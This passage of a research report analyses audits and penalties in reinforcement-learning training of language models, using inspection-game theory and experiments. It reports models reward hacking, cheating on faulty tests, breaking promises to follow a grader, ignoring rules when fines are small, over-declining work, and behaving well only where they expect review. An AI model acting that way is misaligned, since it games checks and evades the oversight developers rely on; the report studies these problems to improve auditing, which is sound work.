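The limit applies to rewards, which training normalizes, but not to corrections added to the advantages afterward. The 3.1-fold correction was added this way. For a lone hack among fifteen failures, it changes the advantage from +3.75 to −19.5, which no reward could produce. Developers using GRPO can therefore still make Becker's trade of fewer checks for larger penalties, but they have to apply the penalties after normalization.

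### Predicting a run before it starts

Li and colleagues also used total advantage to predict how runs would end. They had the starting model answer about 1,000 prompts and calculated the hacks' average contribution to advantage under each audit plan. If the value was negative, they predicted that hacking would end below 2%; if it was positive, they predicted that it would stay at 10% or more. They were right for 33 of 39 runs. They had committed to 16 of the 39 predictions in advance, and 13 of those were right. In the other three runs, hacking ended between 2% and 10%.

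The advantage calculation correctly predicted all nine main LeetCode runs, while the deterrence condition correctly predicts only six, missing all three with low-pass audits. However, Li and colleagues did not compare the advantage calculation with any simple alternative, and most of the runs used closely related audit plans in the same two environments.

The calculation also requires knowing which responses are hacks, which is hard to find out with few audits. One set of 1,000 Countdown-Code groups contained 5,250 passes, almost four times as many as low-pass audits check in a whole run.

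Only the sign of the hacks' total advantage was informative, not its size. In the pilot from step 120, Li and colleagues tried a rule that could audit part of a group. It made the hacks' total advantage more negative than low-pass audits did, but hacking ended at 48%, compared with 31% under low-pass audits. They could not establish the cause. One possible cause is that when auditors check only some of the similar hacks in a group, chance determines which ones training punishes and which it reinforces. Their measurements showed that this adds a lot of noise to a single update, whereas auditing the whole group adds none.

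### The accuracy cost of inverse-propensity weighting

Random audits can suppress hacking if the corrections are large enough. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues audited single passes at a rate of 28% and used inverse-propensity weighting, which changed the reward for a caught hack from −0.8 to −5.94. Hacking ended at 0.8% when they did not divide by the standard deviation. When they did so in a further run, the cap weakened the correction and hacking ended at 19%.

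They also tested a correction, which they attribute to Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman's 2026 blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, that avoids the cap. With probability q, auditors check every pass in a group. The method computes how a full audit changes each advantage, then divides that change by q before applying it. For a lone hack in a group of 16 with q = 0.33, the advantage is +3.75 if auditors skip the group and 3.75 − 7.5/0.33, or about −19, if they check it. The average is −3.75, the same as if auditors checked every group.

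The table compares these methods in Countdown-Code over three seeds.

| Method | Hacks in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new problems, compared with low-pass audits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass groups first | Under 1% | |
| Single passes at random, inverse-propensity weighting | Under 1% | 6 to 12 points lower |
| Groups at random, correction divided by q | 0.4–2.2% | 8 to 12 points lower |
| Every pass audited | Under 2% | Between 2 points lower and 2 points higher |

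Cut-off answers do not explain the loss. With inverse-propensity weighting, the models hit the length limit on 3% to 14% of their answers, but when Li and colleagues let the models finish, only 9 of 1,779 cut-off answers were correct. Dividing by the standard deviation does not explain the loss either, because low-pass audits did slightly better without it.

Both random methods aim to match, on average, the update from auditing every pass. Full auditing was about as accurate as low-pass audits, so the harm came from noise in the random methods' updates rather than from the update they aimed to match. When corrections are rare and very large, a group's update is usually wrong in one direction and occasionally very wrong in the other. Low-pass audits do not match the full-audit update even on average, but their updates vary less, and they came within two points of full auditing's accuracy with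 28% of its audits.

In LeetCode, the group correction showed no detectable loss of accuracy, but a loss could easily have been missed, because accuracy barely changed even when half the responses were hacks.

### Auditing to estimate and auditing to train

According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and co-authors recommend concentrating audits on groups with many passes, the opposite of the low-pass rule. The two teams had different goals for their audits. Sakib and co-authors trained no model; they used stored attempts at software-engineering tasks to study how to estimate the training signal that a full test suite would have given, with as little variance as possible. Tax agencies face a similar choice between research audits and operational audits.

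The difference in purpose may not be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of the group correction on Countdown-Code responses, and those probabilities favored groups with few passes. The best allocation for estimation probably depends on where a particular automatic check makes its mistakes. In one run, the chosen probabilities recovered 6.8 of the 8 points of accuracy that uniform probabilities had lost. But calculating them required checking all 5,250 passes in the set of 1,000 groups, and Li and colleagues did not count those checks in the run's budget of about 1,500.

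In principle, audits can be targeted better than under the low-pass rule. In Countdown-Code, a rule based on knowing which responses were hacks matched the low-pass rule's results with 648 audits instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups where an audit would change nothing. No developer has that information in advance, but a monitor could supply some of it. Projected audit correction did much worse, ending the run with 65% hacks, although Li and colleagues had to adapt it to their optimizer and its guarantees do not cover the adapted version.

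### If the audit has a blind spot

All these models have three or four billion parameters, and 40 steps is a short run. The heavy penalty worked until step 20 and then failed, which is a reason to run longer tests. The audits were also unusually good. A program could easily check every response, and Li and colleagues assumed its verdicts were right.

In LeetCode, the audit was the problem's own test suite. Zhang notes that such test suites accept the same wrong programs every time they appear. Suppose a group of 16 contains fourteen failures, one hack the audit catches and one it always misses. Before the audit, both hacks have an advantage of +2.56. With the reflected penalty, the caught hack falls to −2.74 and the missed one rises to +2.74, so each further audit of this kind moves the model toward the hack it misses.

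## When the auditor also responds to incentives

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a program carried out every audit the budget allowed, however few hacks it found. Human inspectors are less consistent, because checking seems a waste of effort when nearly everyone complies. The same problem can arise in training when the auditor is a second model that learns from its own rewards. A penalty for violations then also changes the auditor's behavior, so the penalty's effect may be very different from what Becker's condition predicts.

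### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections, for example to check seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveyed the field that grew out of such work, including its many uses outside arms control.

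In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) works through the simple case of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If every passenger pays, the transport company saves money by not checking. Once it stops checking, passengers gain by not paying, which makes checks worthwhile again. Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them has a reason to change. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

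Let f be the fare, b the fine and e the cost of checking one passenger. By Becker's reasoning, passengers are indifferent when the expected fine, p × b, equals the fare, so that

p = f/b.

If a share v of passengers travel without a ticket, a check brings in v × b on average, so the company is indifferent when

v = e/b.

If the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. Doubling the fine halves both rates.

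Fare dodging falls in this example only because the company keeps the fines. If the fines went to the state and the company valued each catch at a fixed €30, the share of dodgers would be 1.50/30, or 5%, whatever the fine. Doubling the fine would still halve the share of passengers checked, from 5% to 2.5%.

This result is known as the paradox of penalties. The political scientist George Tsebelis explained it by comparing a driver who is tempted to speed with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The comparison fails because police respond to how often drivers speed, while the chance of rain doesn't depend on who carries an umbrella. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) called the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In a mixed equilibrium, the police enforce just often enough to leave drivers indifferent between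 speeding and obeying the limit, and drivers speed just often enough to leave the police indifferent between enforcing and not. Raising the fine changes only the drivers' payoffs, so in this model the police enforce less often and drivers speed as often as before. Tsebelis stated this conclusion in the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

### How far the paradox holds

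The Munich figures only partly fit the theory. According to Avenhaus, the share of passengers checked was roughly f/b. In equilibrium the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time to avoid them.

In laboratory experiments reviewed by Agarwal and colleagues, higher penalties led inspectors to inspect less, as the paradox holds, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Two theoretical papers also dispute the claim that penalties have no effect on offending. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the payoffs into finer parts, filled them in from empirical studies, and found that severity may affect offending. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of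 the Inspection Game* (2025) simulates populations of limited size, in which chance fluctuations matter, and finds that a high penalty suppresses crime very effectively.

The claim that penalties never reduce violations is probably wrong. The claim that heavier penalties lead to less checking has better support, and is more troubling for anyone who relies on penalties to make up for rare checks.

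### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox depends on the inspector being free to stop checking. At a 5% chance of a check, a Munich passenger is indifferent between paying the fare and not paying, and at any higher rate paying is cheaper. A company that commits to a rate just above 5% can therefore get everyone to pay, with almost the same number of checks as before.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that, in a general class of inspection games, the other side stops violating when the inspector commits to the rate it would have used anyway. The inspector gains from this whenever it prefers compliance to violation at that rate. The ticket company doesn't gain, because at a 5% check rate the fines exactly replace the missing fares, and it earns about €2.93 per passenger either way. An inspector guarding nuclear material gains a great deal, because no fine makes up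 for the theft of enough plutonium to build a bomb.

The commitment has to bind, because once everyone complies, the inspector would rather save the cost of checking. Von Stengel describes using a roulette wheel to decide when to inspect, with odds the other side can verify. With such a device, heavier penalties work as Becker described, so doubling the fine lets the company halve its checks without losing compliance. But inspectors bound to random checks cannot use what they know about particular offenders, and that knowledge was valuable in Gujarat.

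A limited stock of inspections is harder to manage, because the inspected side can count how many have been used. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over three months, and a violator loses as much if caught as it gains if not caught. Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector uses the inspection in the first, second or third month with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the inspector commits to these probabilities, the inspected side complies until the inspection has taken place and violates in any month that remains.

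Developers can commit to an audit rate more easily than governments can. A training program that audits each episode with 5% probability will keep doing so even if the audits find nothing for a long time, unless someone changes the code. But this fixes only the audit rate. If the auditor is a model that chooses which responses to challenge, and training shapes those choices, the developer faces the inspection game again.

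### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues modeled this case. A solver answers a prompt, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a full check. Their model uses these quantities:

- p_align is the probability that the solver's answer is aligned, which in their experiments means correct.
- p_audit is the probability that the auditor calls for a check.
- r_A is the solver's reward if a check finds the answer aligned or if nobody checks it.
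- r_M is the solver's reward if a check finds the answer misaligned.
- Ω is the temptation, the extra benefit the solver gets from a misaligned answer. It may change during training.
- r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer.
- r_fp is what the auditor loses by challenging an aligned answer.
- r_audit is what every check costs the auditor.

The solver gains from aligned answers when p_audit × (r_A − r_M) exceeds Ω. The auditor gains from a check when

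(1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit > 0.

Setting both margins to zero gives the equilibrium:

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

The mixed equilibrium exists when the temptation is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, and the auditor gains more from a catch than it loses by checking. In this equilibrium, the solver's rewards affect only the audit rate, and the auditor's rewards affect only the alignment rate.

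For example, let r_A = 1, r_M = −1 and Ω = 0.5, and suppose the auditor gains 1 from a catch and loses 0.2 for a check and 0.3 for a false alarm. The table shows what happens when the developer changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Rewards | Audit rate | Aligned answers | Misaligned answers nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 62% | 29% |
| Caught solver gets −4 instead of −1 | 10% | 62% | 35% |
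| Catch worth 2 instead of 1 | 25% | 78% | 16% |
| Check costs 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 25% | 73% | 20% |

The heavier penalty does not change the share of aligned answers, and it makes matters slightly worse because more of the bad answers go unchecked. To improve the solver's behavior at this equilibrium, the developer has to make auditing more rewarding for the auditor.

### Why the rewards change during training

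A developer wants a solver that always gives aligned answers and an auditor that rarely has to check them. No fixed rewards of this kind make that outcome stable, because if the auditor stops checking, the solver still has an incentive to give misaligned answers and no penalty to deter it.

Training may not reach the mixed equilibrium either. If audits are frequent, updates make the solver more honest. Audits then catch less, so updates make the auditor less active, and the solver drifts back toward bad answers until auditing is worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues point out that common learning methods can circle a mixed equilibrium indefinitely instead of settling on it. But because training is slow, the developer might be able to hold the two models near a good outcome that isn't an equilibrium by changing the rewards along the way.

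Nobody can calculate in advance which rewards will do this. The developer sees only noisy samples of how the two models behave after training on a given set of rewards. The researchers therefore treated the choice as a bandit problem. They wrote eight sets of rewards, called profiles, some of which paid more for declining to answer, others for catching errors. The training loop then repeats four steps:

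1. A controller picks one profile.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed.
3. The developer scores the pair on problems kept out of training.
4. The controller updates its estimate of that profile's value.

The score is separate from the rewards and reflects what the developer cares about. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone counts 1, a caught error 0.5, a declined problem 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1.

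The controller uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each profile from a bell curve centered on its average score and picks the profile with the highest value. The curve is wide for profiles with few recent trials, so the controller keeps returning to them. Older scores count for less, because a profile that suited the models early in training may not suit them later.

### The coding experiments

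Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model with seven billion parameters. The solver received a problem and either wrote a program or declined. The auditor read the program and either wrote a single test that it predicted the program would fail or accepted the program. The problems' own test suites determined which model was right.

The researchers called a submitted program a hallucination if it failed those tests. The table shows the share of all responses that were hallucinations, across 200 held-out problems with eight responses each.

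| Training | Rewards | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 1 for a correct program, otherwise 0 | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor | Only 0 or 1, fixed | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor | The default profile, fixed | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor | Chosen by the controller | 28.6% |

The rate in the last row is 52% below the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest tasks, the rate was 56.75% with the controller and 84% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, a relative reduction of 32%.

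The run with the default profile failed in the way the inspection game suggests. By round 46 of 80, the auditor was letting 99.7% of programs pass. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left too little for the auditor to gain. That can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the solver's held-out responses were still wrong at the end. The default profile took 2 points from the auditor for an unusable test and 1 for a false alarm, but none for letting a bad program pass. Under those rewards, an auditor that is bad at writing tests would learn to let programs pass even if the solver never improved.

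### Fewer wrong answers, but also fewer answers

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. To test whether it declined the right problems, the researchers made it attempt all of them. On the held-out set, its programs failed 86% of the time on problems it would have declined, compared with 58% overall. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 99% and 85%. The solver had therefore learned to decline many of the problems it would get wrong. But the original model's hallucination rate on LiveCodeBench was also about 85%, so the solver had not become noticeably better at solving those problems.

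Training with the controller lowered the developer's own score on LiveCodeBench. It fell below the scores of the original model and the two runs that rewarded only correctness, because the developer declined so often. The scoring may also have contributed. A wrong program scores 0.5 if the auditor catches it, while a declined problem scores only 0.1, so when the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors, submitting a program that is certain to be wrong scores better on average than declining.

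Rewarding a solver for declining can also make it decline almost everything. When the solver trained alone and received 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the held-out problems and every LiveCodeBench problem. On average, declining should earn more than attempting only when the chance of success is below 10%. GRPO's comparisons within groups probably explain why the solver declined more often than this threshold justifies. If one of eight responses declines and the other seven fail, the normalized advantage of declining is about +2.5, however small the reward. Declining also takes the same few characters on every problem, so a habit of declining learned on hard problems spreads easily to the rest.

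### What the controller contributed

Each training method had only one run, so chance could account for part of the differences. There is also reason to doubt that the controller's choices caused them. At the end of training, its estimates for the eight profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and it had used each profile between 8 and 11 times. Picking profiles at random would produce a similar pattern, and the researchers report no run that used random selection.

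The mixture of profiles may have helped by itself. The solver received a reward of 0.55 for declining in 11 of the 80 rounds and 0.2 in another 8, while the fixed rewards for declining were never above 0.1. A fixed profile with a somewhat higher reward for declining might have produced a similar solver, or the solver might have collapsed like the one trained alone.

Other tests fit the idea that the models need time to adapt to each profile. With the same total training, 40 longer rounds gave better results than 80, and 160 shorter rounds gave worse results than 80. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the main run, later solvers generally did better whichever auditor they faced, but auditors performed best after about a quarter of the training. An auditor with three billion parameters also worked with the larger solver.

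### Random review of the auditor

In these experiments a test suite exposed every error, including those the auditor missed. For work that no program can grade, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a reliable judge, such as a human expert, every answer the auditor flags and a random share ρ of the rest. The random draw comes after both models have acted, and neither sees it. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet trained models this way.

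If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, the developer can penalize both models. If the auditor's penalty is m, failing to flag a wrong answer reduces its reward by ρm on average. In the simple model, this has the same effect as adding ρm to the reward for a catch. In the earlier example, reviewing 5% of unflagged answers with m = 20 would raise the equilibrium share of aligned answers from 62% to 78%.

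Random review also restores some of the developer's power to commit, because the auditor can't lower ρ. With a perfect judge, random review alone deters the solver once ρ × (r_A − r_M) exceeds Ω. In the example, with ρ at 5%, r_M would have to be below −9. Heavier penalties therefore become useful again, unless the training method cancels them by normalizing rewards.

The auditor's choices matter again if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge penalizes 80% of the wrong answers it sees and 20% of the right ones, and a badly trained or colluding auditor flags every right answer and no wrong ones. With ρ at 5%, a wrong answer has a 4% chance of being penalized and a right answer has a 20% chance. Raising the penalty would then push the solver toward wrong answers.

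## Models that anticipate being reviewed

A penalty in training usually changes a model's behavior only after the model has given the penalized answer, but a model that has learned about its own training might predict what a grader is likely to check and choose its answer accordingly. Deterrence in the legal sense works through the expectation of a penalty, so only a model that makes such predictions can be deterred. It is also the only kind of model that can behave differently when it expects no review.

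In *Remedies for Robots*, the legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2019) describe a drone that learned from experience without anticipating review. Engineers were training it to fly toward the center of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off, and someone carried it back inside to start again. The drone began turning away from the center whenever it came near the edge, because leaving had always led to a new start closer to the middle. It needed no concept of the engineers or of being carried to learn this.

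*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a scoring program in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

### Can a sanction deter a machine?

Courts can rely on most people wanting to stay out of jail, but Lemley and Casey argue that a sanction affects a machine only if its decision procedure takes the sanction into account. Programmers can arrange this with an absolute rule, such as never entering an intersection on red, which works like an injunction. Or they can attach a penalty to entering on red, which works like legal liability. With a penalty, the car's software compares the time saved with a small chance of a modest fine and a somewhat higher chance of an accident.

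Lemley and Casey expect most machines to weigh the costs of breaking a law rather than follow absolute rules, because an absolute rule requires programmers to foresee every exception. For example, a car may need to run a red light to avoid an oncoming truck. They conclude that robots will resemble what the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", who obeys the law only when breaking it would cost him more than obeying it.

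Becker's rare, heavy penalties are unusually well suited to robots. A 10% chance of ten years in prison may deter people as well as the certainty of one year, but it seems unfair to the few who are caught. Robots would take both the probability and the size of the penalty into account, and people are unlikely to feel much sympathy for a harshly punished robot. Lemley and Casey also see practical obstacles, because someone has to estimate how many violations go undetected and program the right multiplier into the machine, and no fine will deter a robot that is indifferent to money.

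Later experiments with language models give reasons to doubt both the preference for rare penalties and the comparison with the bad man. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested rare, heavy penalties in training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its rewards came from a learned scoring model that overrated some answers. An audit replaced that score with the average of two more reliable ones and fined the trained model if the first score had been much too high. The researchers varied the audit rate and adjusted the fine to keep the expected fine the same. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning.

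| Audit rate | Fine per unit of excess score | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, heavy fines barely improved the answers, although they roughly halved the share of the reward gain that came from overrating. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Their training did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a few fined answers dominated each update. Advantages fell as low as −28.7 at the 2% audit rate, compared with −7.5 at 20%.

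More frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores, which could help even without a fine. At the 5% rate, audits without fines raised the figure to 68.0%, a gain about a third as large as with fines. The researchers did not run this check at 20%, so accurate scores may explain a larger share of the gain there.

Lemley and Casey had in mind a machine that calculates the expected penalty before it acts, but this model encountered the audits only through its rewards. Their argument for rare penalties might still hold for a model that anticipates those penalties.

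### How training can teach a model to follow its grader

As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

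The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model might disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. Training on documents makes both less likely.

The method was applied to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

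The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated broken promises, even though no audit had penalized one in the meantime. This change is much closer to legal deterrence than an ordinary training update is, and it resembles the effect of the warning letters in Uruguay.

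The same trend appeared with preferences that have no moral content, such as using double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Behavior changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

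Training a model to hack can have a similar effect. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 percentage points for a version trained to hack.

Højmark and colleagues argue that following the grader is a general strategy. Working out what the grader will reward succeeds in almost every environment, whereas a trick for one programming environment is useless in the next. They therefore expect more reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, and doubt that a wider range of training tasks would remove it. A model that predicts the grader correctly would earn high reward on the new tasks too, so training would not correct the behavior.

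### Telling models the odds

Uruguay's tax authority told firms their chance of an audit, and the figure made little difference. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on twelve language models, with the odds given in words. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation called for suppliers with an environmental certificate on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

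Some prompts did not mention a penalty. Others described an unlikely audit with a $2,400 fine, a possible audit with a $4,800 fine, or a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so even a guaranteed fine of $2,400 would only cancel the gain. A fine of $7,200 deters a company that is indifferent to risk if the chance of an audit exceeds one-third.

The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier. In the first two columns of results, the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers. In the last two, it described the regulation without a command.

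| Model | Command, no penalty mentioned | Command, small fine | Description, no penalty mentioned | Description, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Mentioning a small fine often reduced compliance. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, in which more parents collected their children late after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. A simpler explanation is that a model told only that a regulation exists may assume a serious penalty, and mentioning a small fine corrects that assumption. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also cannot show whether the likelihood of a fine or its size mattered more,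 since both rose together.

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as Becker's theory predicts once the prompt named a penalty. It followed the command 34% of the time when the fine was small and 100% when it was large. But GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick followed the command at least 90% of the time whatever the prompt said about penalties. This contradicts Lemley and Casey's view that a machine will obey only when disobeying costs more than obeying. No one programmed these models with a penalty for breaking this regulation, and their training seems to have made them tend to follow rules.

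That tendency has limits. When the prompt described the regulation without a command, mentioned the small fine and added an urgent deadline, each of the twelve models complied at most 9% of the time. Each combination of model and prompt had at most 25 trials, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The company would pay the fine, so the experiment tested how models weigh a penalty to someone else.

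Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied audits of a model's reports about its answers. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An audit replaces one part several times and measures how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its rating and the measured rate. With few replacements, the measurement is noisy, so even a truthful rating receives a small penalty on average.

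Suppose two parts each have a true influence of 0.5, and the auditor can check one of them using three replacements. If the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, truthful ratings lose 0.083 on average, while rating both parts at zero loses nothing because neither is checked. If each part has a fixed 50% chance of a check, truthful ratings still lose 0.083 on average, but rating both at zero loses 0.333.

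Auditors can also choose some audits in advance and the rest based on the ratings. In this example, truthful ratings do better than zeros once more than a quarter of the audits are chosen in advance. When Zhang and colleagues made the payoffs explicit, five commercial models switched almost perfectly between truthful ratings and zeros as the audit rule changed. Language models can therefore respond to a stated audit rule far more precisely than Uruguayan firms did.

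A notice that doesn't state the odds of review has less predictable effects. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) assigned impossible coding tasks to 420 teams of three agents and told them not to discuss the tasks. They also told half the teams that a human auditor would review their chat. Forbidden discussion doubled in those teams. The agents may have seen the chat as a place to report the broken tasks, since someone would be reading it. In an earlier study, Ozer and a co-author found that a notice about audits of the agents' file changes had only weak effects on cheating.

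### Seeing another agent caught

Public punishment is supposed to deter everyone who hears about it. Okamoto and colleagues found such an effect when they told the purchasing assistants that another company had been fined. With the small fine and no command, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the change was statistically significant for only two models.

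*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found a much weaker effect among programming agents. Each agent received a problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code that special-cased the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

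When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96% of agents cheated too. The rate fell to 68% when the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

It is unclear how much of this cheating came from seeing the rejected code. Agents working alone cheated in 44% of cases when the prompt said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 6% cheated. Seeing a rejected cheat encouraged cheating if 6% is the right comparison, but made little difference if 44% is.

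Vaid suggests that the record may act both as permission and as a source of working code. A rejection removes the permission, but the code is still visible. This could explain why the results differed from those of the purchasing experiment, where the assistants learned nothing about how to break the rule from news of a fine because they could already see the cheaper suppliers.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. When an unlabeled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

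Most of these experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and the results do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The agents' parameters never changed, so the cheating spread through what the agents read. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A developer who shares audit findings with working agents might therefore do better to describe the violation and the rule than to show the code. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

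### When a model can recognize review

A model that can detect which episodes might be reviewed could behave well only in those. Deciding by coin flip whether to review an episode, after the model has committed to its answer, does not hide which episodes are eligible.

Let u be the share of episodes that the model recognizes as exempt from review. If its violation rate is v where review is possible and w in the exempt episodes, the overall rate is

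(1 − u) × v + u × w.

Random reviews estimate only v, the violation rate among episodes that can be reviewed. Suppose the model can recognize that 30% of episodes are exempt from review, and it violates the rule in half of those and in no others. The overall violation rate is then 15%, but 300 random reviews would find no violations and suggest an upper limit of about 1%. More reviews would make the estimate of v more precise but would still miss the violations in exempt episodes.

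A developer may create exempt episodes by accident, by reviewing attempts only in training or only on tasks whose format differs from ordinary requests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models noticing such differences. In one, GPT-5.5 interpreted a stated conflict between a grader's preference and a user's as a test and wrote the code the user would want. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat to make it look less like a test.

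A model can also be wrong about which episodes might be reviewed. If it suspects that any episode might be, it may behave well in all of them for as long as the suspicion lasts. If it mistakes a reviewed episode for an exempt one, the reviewer sees how it behaves when it expects no review. Ordinary audits of a reward-seeking model may never reveal that behavior.

Developers can test whether episodes eligible for review look different from the rest by training a classifier to tell them apart using only what the model sees before it answers. If the classifier does better than chance, the model could in principle pick up the same cues. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that there are no cues, because a more capable model may notice some that the classifier misses.
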